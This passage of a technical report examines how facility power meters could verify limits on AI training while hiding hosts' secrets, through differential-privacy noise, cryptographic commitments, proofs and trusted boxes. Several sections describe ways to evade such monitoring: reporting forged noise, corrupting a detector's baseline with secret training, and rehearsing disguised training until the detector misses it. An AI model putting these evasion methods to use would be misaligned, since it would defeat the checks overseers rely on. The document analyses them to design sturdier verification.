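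The scheme hid the timing of an activity much better than the fact that somebody was home. An attacker who knew an appliance's power pattern and usual times of use still missed its starting time by at least 1.7 hours. But presence at home affects many readings, and each uses some of the privacy budget. ε became high over longer periods, even in large groups.

### Noise from a battery

Noise in the reported readings doesn't protect a home from someone who measures the power line directly, and Giaconi and colleagues point out that an eavesdropper could do this with a separate probe outside the house. *Differentially Private Smart Metering with Battery Recharging* (Backes and Meiser, 2012) instead uses a home battery to add noise to the power the home actually draws.

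A battery that is large enough for load hiding may be too small to add this noise. Hiding whether a 2-kilowatt heater ran during a given half hour, with ε = 1, requires noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 kilowatts, which typically changes the battery's charge by about 1.4 kilowatt-hours per reading. After 48 independent readings, the charge would typically have drifted by almost 10 kilowatt-hours, more than twice the 4.2 usable kilowatt-hours of McLaughlin and colleagues' battery.

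Laplace noise can also be arbitrarily large, but a battery has a maximum power. If a battery can add at most 7 kilowatts to the meter reading, a reading of 8 kilowatts proves that something else in the home is running. The strict definition of differential privacy rules this out, because it doesn't allow an output that is possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbor.

Backes and Meiser study how the battery's capacity and power limits interact, and propose noise cascading, a method that recharges the battery while preserving the privacy guarantee. Zhao, Jung and colleagues (2014) continued this line of work in *Achieving differential privacy of data disclosure in the smart grid*. *Cost-Friendly Differential Privacy for Smart Meters* presents later schemes that also lower the electricity bill in simulation.

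Arrieta and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, a battery policy that limits mutual information whatever the statistics of the home's demand. With a battery that could run the home at full demand for ten readings, the policy would leak at most about 0.1 bits per reading. The controller has to forecast whether the battery would run empty during each block of readings. This limit, unlike a small ε, doesn't rule out a rare reading that reveals a lot.

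### Telling some analysts how much noise there is

A treaty might seem to need noise that affects a rival company more than the verifier. Xiao, Alduaij and Weng attempt something similar for homes in *A Unified Privacy-Preserving Framework for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*. They add Gaussian noise to a home's total power and tell authorized analysts the variance of the noise, but not the individual random values. The analysts can then adjust the disaggregation software to expect that much error.

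Xiao and colleagues tested this on household data with one reading a minute, using a month for training and ten days for testing. They defined neighboring datasets as two power readings that differ in one appliance's consumption, and assumed that an appliance can change the total by about 1,000 watts. The table shows F1 scores for detecting whether appliances were on.

| Standard deviation of the noise | ε for each reading | Authorized analyst | Unauthorized analyst |
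|---|---|---|---|
| 500 W | 6.21 | 0.798 | 0.643 |
| 1,000 W | 3.11 | 0.783 | 0.523 |
| 1,500 W | 2.07 | 0.776 | 0.407 |

Differential privacy doesn't explain the wide gap between the two analysts, because it limits what anyone can learn, including an observer who knows exactly how the noise works. If authorized analysts can still detect appliances well, the guarantee is too weak over a series of readings to stop them. Xiao and colleagues set δ to 0.01 per reading, and by their own formula these values add up. After 100 readings, or 1 hour and 40 minutes, the total δ reaches 1 and the definition no longer restricts anything.

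The variance is also hard to keep secret. When no appliance is switching, nearly all the change from one reading to the next is noise, so an outsider with a day of readings could probably estimate the variance to within a few percent. Xiao and colleagues suggest changing the noise settings periodically, but an outsider could repeat the estimate after each change. They tested unauthorized software that ignored the noise but did not test software that measured it first.

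The framework would have a further problem under a treaty because the authorized analyst would be the verifier, one of the parties from whom the host wants to keep its technical methods secret.

### What to protect at an AI facility

The agreement has to define neighboring datasets before anyone can calculate the noise for a facility meter. In a neighborhood, the natural definition is two datasets that differ in one home's data. Several definitions are possible for a facility, and they lead to very different amounts of noise. Neither the household schemes nor the studies of AI monitoring work through this question, so the calculations below are inferences from both.

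Adding enough noise to protect a single chip would be easy, but it wouldn't hide a training run. In a 100-megawatt facility with 100,000 chips of 1 kilowatt each, protecting one chip at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4 kilowatts. But a training run changes the power of all its chips together, so the effective ε for a run on every chip is 100,000.

Adding enough noise to protect a job would hide the run itself. If one job can supply 90 of the 100 megawatts, λ is 90 megawatts, and the noise has a standard deviation of 127 megawatts. A facility drawing 100 megawatts could easily report 200 megawatts, or less than zero. The noise would fall to 1.4% of the reported figure only if that figure were the total for about 90 such facilities, or 9,000 megawatts, and the total wouldn't show which facility ran the job.

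To protect a host, the readings must look much the same whether or not the host takes part. This could work for a published national total, in which each company is a small part, but it can't work for a meter whose purpose is to check one host.

| Protected unit | Largest change in the reading | Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 kW | 1.4 kW |
| One large job | 90 MW | 127 MW |
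| The whole facility | 100 MW | 141 MW |

### The limit on detection

The trouble with protecting a job doesn't come from the Laplace mechanism, and no cleverer kind of noise would solve it. Let D₁ be the facility's readings with an undeclared run and D₀ the readings without it. If the guarantee protects jobs, these datasets are neighbors. Let S be all the outputs that would make the verifier raise an alarm. The true-positive rate is then P[M(D₁) ∈ S], and the false-positive rate is P[M(D₀) ∈ S]. Substituting them into the definition gives

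true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate

With a total ε of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the verifier can catch at most 2.7% of undeclared runs. An alarm that went off at random 1% of the time would catch 1%. The limit holds for every detector because a detector only processes the released output.

| Total ε | Most undeclared runs detectable with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
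| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | 99% |

The ε in this table covers everything the verifier ever receives about the run, so monitoring for longer doesn't help the verifier unless the agreement allows the total ε to grow. The weaker (ε, δ) version of the definition adds only δ to the detection rate, which is negligible if δ is as small as it should be.

Kimpson and colleagues' tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in simulation, with 1% false alarms. To allow the same performance, noisy meter data would have to be released with an ε of at least 4.6. An observer who began with even odds on whether a run was happening could then be right up to 99% of the time, which leaves the run almost no privacy. An ε small enough to protect the run would make the meter almost useless to the verifier.

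A verifier with other evidence faces the same restriction. Suppose satellite images lead it to estimate a 10% probability of an undeclared run. With a total ε of 1, the meter data can multiply the odds by at most 2.72, so the verifier's estimate can't rise above about 23%.

Job-level protection prevents the permitted inference. The household schemes avoid this conflict because a utility wants to know about the neighborhood as a whole, and no single home affects the answer much. But a treaty verifier is looking for a single job, which this protection could hide.

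### Protecting only short events

A weaker guarantee could cover brief events instead of whole jobs. Two power traces would count as neighbors if they differed only during one short period. An observer couldn't be sure whether a particular event occurred, but the guarantee would be weaker for longer activities, and a run of several weeks could remain visible.

Suppose the host wants to protect any change of up to 30 megawatts lasting one second, such as the dip in one training cycle. The meter takes four readings a second, enough to record the full range of training cadences. Such a change can alter four readings by 30 megawatts each, so λ is 120 megawatts for ε = 1, and the noise in every reading has a standard deviation of 170 megawatts.

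A single reading would be meaningless, but averages would soon become informative. After one minute, the average of 240 readings has a standard error of 11 megawatts, so a job that raises the facility's power by 60 megawatts would stand out by more than five standard errors. After a day, the standard error falls to 0.3 megawatts.

The iteration time also persists, so an observer can recover it by averaging. Suppose a run's power falls from 100 to 70 megawatts for a third of every second, and its iterations vary by 10%, as in Ko and Zhu's model. In one 16-second frame, the kind the tracker uses, the run would raise the strength at its iteration frequency by only about 7% above the noise, which is far too little to notice. But a day has 5,400 such frames, and averaging them reduces the uncertainty to about 1.4%. The increase would then be about five standard errors after a day and about 13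 after a week. Recovery would take longer if the iteration time drifted, and this rough calculation needs a test on simulated traces.

The guarantee never covered the iteration time, so it hasn't failed in this case. A day contains about 86,400 cycles, and ε = 1 applied to one of them.

The noise would hinder the verifier at least as much as it would hinder a rival trying to learn the iteration time. A rise of 60 megawatts doesn't show that a job is training, so the verifier also needs to detect the rhythm, and with this much noise the tracker could no longer find it in five minutes. By the time the verifier had enough readings to detect the rhythm, a rival could use the same readings to work out the iteration time.

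Event-level noise works better for secrets that are brief. For example, the host might want to hide a ten-minute interruption that lowers its power by 60 megawatts, perhaps because it would expose a hardware fault. If the meter releases hourly averages, the interruption changes them by only 10 megawatts in total, even if it starts in one hour and ends in the next. For ε = 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 14 megawatts per reading. A 60-megawatt job that ran for a day would still stand out by about 20 standard errors.

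| What the trace contains | Four readings a second, protecting one-second events | Hourly averages, protecting ten-minute interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a long 60 MW job | Visible within about a minute | Visible within hours |
| One protected event | Hidden | Hidden |
| Iteration time | Recoverable in about a day or more | Hidden by the averaging |
| Rhythm that suggests training | Recoverable in about a day or more | Removed by the averaging |

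The hourly design could support an agreement that limits a site's total energy use or requires it to stay off. It can't distinguish training from inference, so it would have to be combined with another check. Its privacy guarantee weakens if interruptions are frequent, since ten of them together have an ε of 10. A host might therefore be unable to hide that its hardware is unreliable, though it could still hide when any one fault occurred.

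### Who generates the noise

Household schemes mostly rely on a tamper-resistant meter to add the noise correctly. Customers have little reason to interfere with it, and one who did would barely affect the total. At an AI facility, however, both sides have a motive to cheat.

If the host generates the noise, it can choose values that suit it instead of random ones. It could hide an undeclared 60-megawatt job by reporting "noise" of −60 megawatts, and a verifier that receives only the final numbers couldn't tell. Acs and Castelluccia's extra shares don't solve this, because they protect customers against too little noise, while the verifier's concern is noise that the host has made up.

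A verifier that generates the noise can also subtract it. Giaconi and colleagues describe a household scheme in which the utility sets the total amount of noise and later removes it to recover the correct sum. This can still protect each home, because the utility learns only the sum across many homes. With a single facility, the sum is the power trace that the host wanted to protect.

The noise therefore has to depend on both parties, while remaining unknown to the verifier. Standard cryptographic tools suggest a procedure, though none of these metering schemes includes it:

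1. The host chooses a secret random number and gives the verifier a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the number without revealing it.
2. The meter takes a reading and stores it so that nobody can change it.
3. The verifier announces a random number of its own.
4. A device combines the two numbers, uses the result to generate the noise, and releases the noisy reading.

The verifier can't calculate the noise because it doesn't know the host's number. The host has to commit to that number before seeing the verifier's, so it can't choose the noise. The order of the steps also prevents the host from learning the noise in advance and timing an undeclared job to match it.

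Both sides still have to trust the device in the last step, since a faulty or rigged one could leak the original reading or add the wrong noise. The host could reveal its secret numbers after a few years to let the verifier check the old calculations, but this would also expose the old readings. To let the verifier check the noise without exposing the readings, the host would have to prove that the device calculated the noise correctly from a reading that stays hidden.

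A battery would avoid the question of false reports, since the meter would record the facility's actual draw. It would also protect the host if a rival secretly measured the supply line. But the battery would have to be very powerful to produce the noise for one-second events, because that noise has a standard deviation of 170 megawatts, more than the facility's entire demand. The hourly design's noise of 14 megawatts is feasible, but it would typically shift the battery's charge by about 70 megawatt-hours over a day. The host would also control the battery, so the verifier would again have no assurance that the noise was random.

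## Proving facts about readings that stay hidden

A host that added noise to its own readings would have to show that it had followed the rules without revealing the original readings. Households have a similar problem when the price of electricity changes during the day. The supplier needs to know that the bill is right, but an itemized bill would show when the household used power.

Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, showed that a customer can calculate the bill at home and prove it correct without revealing any meter readings. By then, privacy concerns had jeopardized the mandatory rollout of smart meters in the Netherlands. Rial and Danezis blamed the deadlock on the assumption that smart metering has to be intrusive.

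### Proving a bill

The method relies on commitments, the digital fingerprints introduced earlier. The owner can later open a commitment by revealing the number and a random value, called the opening. For each reading, the meter makes a commitment, adds a serial number and signs both. It gives the customer the reading, the opening and the signature. At the end of the billing period, the customer works out the total and sends it to the supplier with the signed commitments. The signatures stop the customer from inventing readings, and the serial numbers prevent leaving any out.

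Time-of-use billing is the simplest case, because the supplier already knows the price that applies to each reading. A commitment to a reading x with opening r has the form

C = g^x · h^r

Here g and h are public numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large number. Multiplying two commitments adds the readings inside them, and raising a commitment to a power multiplies its reading by that power. The supplier can therefore apply the prices without opening any commitment. This invented bill has three readings.

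| Reading | Energy | Opening | Price per kilowatt-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 kWh | 41 | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| 2 | 5 kWh | 17 | 30 cents | 150 cents |
| 3 | 1 kWh | 63 | 20 cents | 20 cents |

The customer reports a bill of 190 cents and a combined opening of 10 × 41 + 30 × 17 + 20 × 63, or 2,180. The supplier calculates C₁^10 · C₂^30 · C₃^20 and checks that it equals g^190 · h^2180. The supplier can't tell whether the household used 2, 5 and 1 kilowatt-hours or 5, 4 and 1, which would cost the same. Real openings are hundreds of digits long, so the supplier can't find them by trial. A customer who claimed to owe 160 cents would need another opening that fits the same commitments, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

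Some tariffs also depend on how much the customer uses. In an example from Rial and Danezis, the first 3 units cost 2 each, the next 4 cost 5 each, and any further units cost 8 each, so 9 units cost 42. A supplier that knew which rate applied would learn roughly how large the reading was. To prevent this, the supplier signs every line of the tariff in advance. The customer then proves that the hidden reading falls within the range on one of the signed lines, and that the price follows from that line. This is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the supplier that the claim is true and reveals nothing else.

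Rial and Danezis measured performance on one core of a server processor. The table shows their results at the stronger security setting for 1,000 readings, about three weeks of half-hourly data.

| | Price depends only on the time | Price also depends on the hidden amount |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove the bill | 0.004 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Time to check it | 0.035 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 250 kilobytes | About 10.6 megabytes |

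They estimated that one core could check three weeks of time-of-use bills for all 27 million British homes in about 12 days. The meter does little extra work. *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014), a set of OWASP slides by Danezis, says that even 8-bit microcontrollers can make the commitments in the time available. Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss later extended the model to several meters and users, and made the proofs more efficient for some complicated tariffs.

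A proof hides everything except the answer, but the answer can reveal the readings. If the three prices were 10,000, 100 and 1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the supplier could read 1, 5 and 2 kilowatt-hours from the digits of a 10,502-cent bill. Anyone who wants to keep their readings private therefore has to check the formula as well as the proof.

### Calculating the bill in a trusted box

A simpler approach is to have a trusted device in the home do the calculation. *Secure and Privacy-Friendly Local Electricity Trading and Billing in Smart Grid* (2018) describes Petrlic's proposal to put a trusted module in each meter to calculate the customer's bill. Commitments can also be combined with extra hardware, as in *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (2010), where a plug-in component supplies the commitments that the proof of the bill relies on.

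Germany has deployed a trusted box, the smart-meter gateway, between buildings' meters and the outside world. The Federal Office for Information Security sets its security requirements. For a tariff with fixed price periods, the gateway can add up the consumption at each price and send out only the totals. It can also send quarter-hourly readings, which suppliers use for prices that follow the market, so a customer's privacy depends partly on the contract.

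Rial and Danezis argue against calculating the bill inside the meter, because this makes the meter more expensive and harder to certify, and a new tariff may require a software update. The bill is also only as reliable as that software, and the utility that provides the meter has little reason to spend money on its customers' privacy. Microsoft's *Privacy-Preserving Metering for Smart-Grids* (2016) points out that a proof lets anyone check a disputed bill without trusting the device that calculated it.

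But a trusted box can run complicated software as easily as any other computer, while proofs take much more computation once the calculation goes beyond weighted sums. This matters at an AI facility, where a verifier wants to know more than a total.

### From a tariff to a training detector

At a facility, equipment that both sides had inspected could keep the raw readings inside, run an agreed detector such as the cadence tracker, and release only a verdict.

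A proof could replace the box if the question were simple enough. A meter that takes four readings a second produces 345,600 a day. Checking a weighted sum of those readings would take about 12 seconds at the speed Rial and Danezis measured for time-of-use bills.

The tracker's result would be much harder to prove. Measuring one frequency begins with weighted sums, but the software then has to square them, take logarithms, find a median and search for the best path through the frames. To show it isn't training, a host has to prove that no path exceeds the threshold, so it must account for every path. With 36 frames and 23 frequencies, there are about 18,500 possible moves between neighboring frames. If each move took as long to prove as one reading under the more complicated tariff, a five-minute trace would take about 13 minutes to prove and 27 to check. This is a rough extrapolation from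 2010 billing software, and newer processors and proof methods should be faster.

Both detailed proposals for AI facilities rely mainly on secure rooms or hardware instead of such proofs. In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose, the verifier would run the computers, and the host would block radio signals and check people as they left. The output might be only "pass" or "fail". The software could run a fixed test, or human inspectors could design new tests as they went. Inspectors would be more flexible, but they would see intermediate results and remember them. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspectors' work, since an operator could erase their memory afterwards.

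*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates recording evidence from examining it. Devices on the network cables record data passing between the host's computers. The verifier receives only signed commitments to the data, and the host keeps the originals. Later, the verifier picks records at random, and the host must submit them to an isolated evaluation room, which releases an answer in an agreed format. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup, in case they become practical.

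Random checks can deter a host from forbidden work without covering every record. If 1% of the records contain such work, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those records, though the test must then recognize the work. Cankaya reasons that a host that wants to stay in the agreement can't risk being caught even once.

Cankaya doubts that broad measures, such as the share of computing used for training, would be enough to enforce an agreement, and so wants evidence about every piece of AI work. But the same procedure could work for power readings. A day of readings at four bytes each takes up only 1.4 megabytes, so storage would be no obstacle. Each commitment would need a random opening, because a power reading has so few plausible values that a verifier could otherwise find it by trying them all.

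| Part of the system | Household metering | Power data at AI facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commitments to readings | Working billing software | Proposed by Cankaya for network data; the use for power is an inference |
| Proof of the result | Implemented and timed for bills | A backup plan in Cankaya's design |
| Trusted box | Deployed in Germany | Proposed by Baker and colleagues |
| The calculation itself | A published tariff | Detectors tested on single chips or in simulation |

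### Information barriers in warhead inspections

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they want to confirm that a sealed container holds a plutonium part from a warhead, because the radiation measurements that would show this can also reveal the weapon's design. An *information barrier* takes the measurements, analyzes them internally and displays only whether the object passed.

In August 2000, American laboratories demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. It measured a plutonium part from a nuclear weapon and used red and green lights to answer six agreed questions, including whether the mass of plutonium exceeded a threshold. The visitors could see detailed data only when the system measured unclassified test material.

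The demonstration is a useful precedent because the equipment produced an answer about a real secret object while the data stayed hidden. It also suggests testing a box at an AI facility by feeding it power traces that contain no secrets and comparing its answers with the correct ones. But the demonstration did not settle how Russian inspectors could trust equipment that the Americans had built and controlled.

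The object being measured is also very different, because a host can change its power draw at any time, while the owner of a piece of plutonium can't change its composition from one minute to the next. A facility's box would have to give reliable results for years about a load that the host could redesign.

### When the calculation is right but the verdict is wrong

A tariff defines the correct bill, so a proof that the customer applied it correctly shows that the bill is right. A detector only estimates what the chips were doing, so its verdict could be a false alarm or a miss even if a proof showed that the box ran the agreed software on the genuine readings.

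Detectors that compare a facility with recordings of permitted work can also fail if the host secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the recordings. Kimpson, whose monitor failed when its recordings were incomplete, tested this. The monitor's threshold was based on 340 five-second windows of declared work. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training, in which training and inference shared the chip without a fixed limit on either.

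The corrupted monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier had no sign of trouble. Running known training on the chip had exposed one of the faulty monitors described earlier, but it would not have exposed this one, which still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

A proof about the later calculation can't fix a bad recording. The verifier would also have to confirm what the chips were doing while the recording was made, for instance by rerunning parts of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware, where the host couldn't secretly run other work. Kimpson notes that these recordings would then have to meet a separate requirement, which is to match the host's chips closely enough.

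### Settling a disputed alarm

Even a cautious detector would routinely raise false alarms in a large system. At the simulated rate for Kimpson and colleagues' evidence-accumulating rule, a hundred compliant facilities would together trigger about one false alarm a week, and real facilities might trigger more.

When an alarm sounds, the two sides could first run the same readings through a second box from a different manufacturer. This would catch a hardware fault without exposing anything new. The commitments would stop the host from substituting readings that look more innocent.

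If the second box confirmed the alarm, the host would have to explain it, perhaps by saying that a large batch of inference had run in regular cycles. The trusted cluster could rerun part of that work, compare its power pattern with the original and report only whether they matched. But the host would have to load its model and data into the cluster, and these may be far more sensitive than the power trace. A rerun on a few chips might also fail to reproduce the power pattern of a whole hall.

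As a last resort, the host could open the commitments for the disputed period. Rial and Danezis's design lets a customer reveal chosen readings this way, and the supplier can check that they are genuine. Opening five minutes of commitments would expose 1,200 readings and leave the rest of the day hidden. But five minutes is long enough to estimate a training run's iteration time, so this could reveal one of the secrets the box was meant to protect.

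Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations. The verifier could then demand more intrusive monitoring in a narrow area, a temporary shutdown of the chips, or a partial penalty. Cankaya wants an agreed procedure that always ends with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating, but asks outside experts how to design one. The draft cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

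Either side could abuse the procedure. A verifier could welcome false alarms because each one brings more access. A host could run harmless jobs that trigger alarms until the verifier stopped taking the alarms seriously. Limiting how often the verifier may demand access would reduce the first danger but worsen the second.

### What repeated verdicts disclose

One verdict reveals little, but a box that reported every five minutes would send 288 a day. For a compliant facility with a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier can usually predict the verdict, so each one carries about 0.08 bits on average. A day's verdicts could still reveal up to 23 bits, several times the roughly 4 bits needed to identify an iteration time among the tracker's 16 steps.

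These are upper limits, and most of the bits might reflect only chance fluctuations in the trace. The box could release far less information by keeping the running total of evidence inside and reporting only a verdict once a day. If false alarms were as rare as in the simulation, a year of daily verdicts from a compliant facility would contain at most about 6 bits.

The limits hold only if the question stays the same. A verifier that could adjust the detector might ask whether a run's cadence was above or below 1 hertz, then keep halving the range. Four answers would identify one of the 16 steps. An agreement would therefore have to fix the detector's settings and treat any change to them as a new request for information. The box should also report on a fixed schedule, because the timing of a verdict could reveal information too.

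A host that knows the test can watch for misuse. Baker and colleagues point out that a host can work out some of what should leave the cluster and look for anything extra. With its own copy of the readings and the software, the host could predict every verdict and challenge any that differed. But it could also practice disguising training until the software stopped detecting it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the tests and keeping others secret, which would make evasion harder but give the host less protection.

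### Trusting the meter, the box and the software

Household schemes rely on a tamper-resistant meter, although Giaconi and colleagues acknowledge that people do attack meters. Rial and Danezis need tamper resistance to rule out collusion between the meter and the customer. At an AI facility, the host controls the building that houses the meter and may have a government's resources. A stolen signing key would also do more damage at a large site, where it could hide an entire training run rather than falsify one household's bill.

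The meter could also expose the host's hidden readings. Rial and Danezis warn that a supplier which provides the meter could choose the starting value of its random number generator, predict every opening and read the hidden data. They propose that the customer make new commitments with their own random numbers, then prove in zero knowledge that the meter signed the readings inside. A host could use the same defense against a meter from the verifier, though the proofs would be slower.

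The box could use chips with built-in security. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on AI models. But Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this type from Intel and AMD.

Cankaya's design is meant to avoid any digital chip that both sides have to trust. Several simple processors from different supply chains would repeat each calculation and compare results. The verifier would rely on hardware from its own country to get a correct answer, while the host would protect its secrets by controlling everything that left the facility. Guards, cameras and random inspections would protect the wiring. Cankaya hopes the system will cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

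Power readings could make the box simpler, because they contain much less data than network traffic. A small processor could probably run the cadence tracker, and both sides could examine its software line by line. They would still have to check the cables by hand, since neither a proof nor a sealed box can account for electricity that bypasses the meter.
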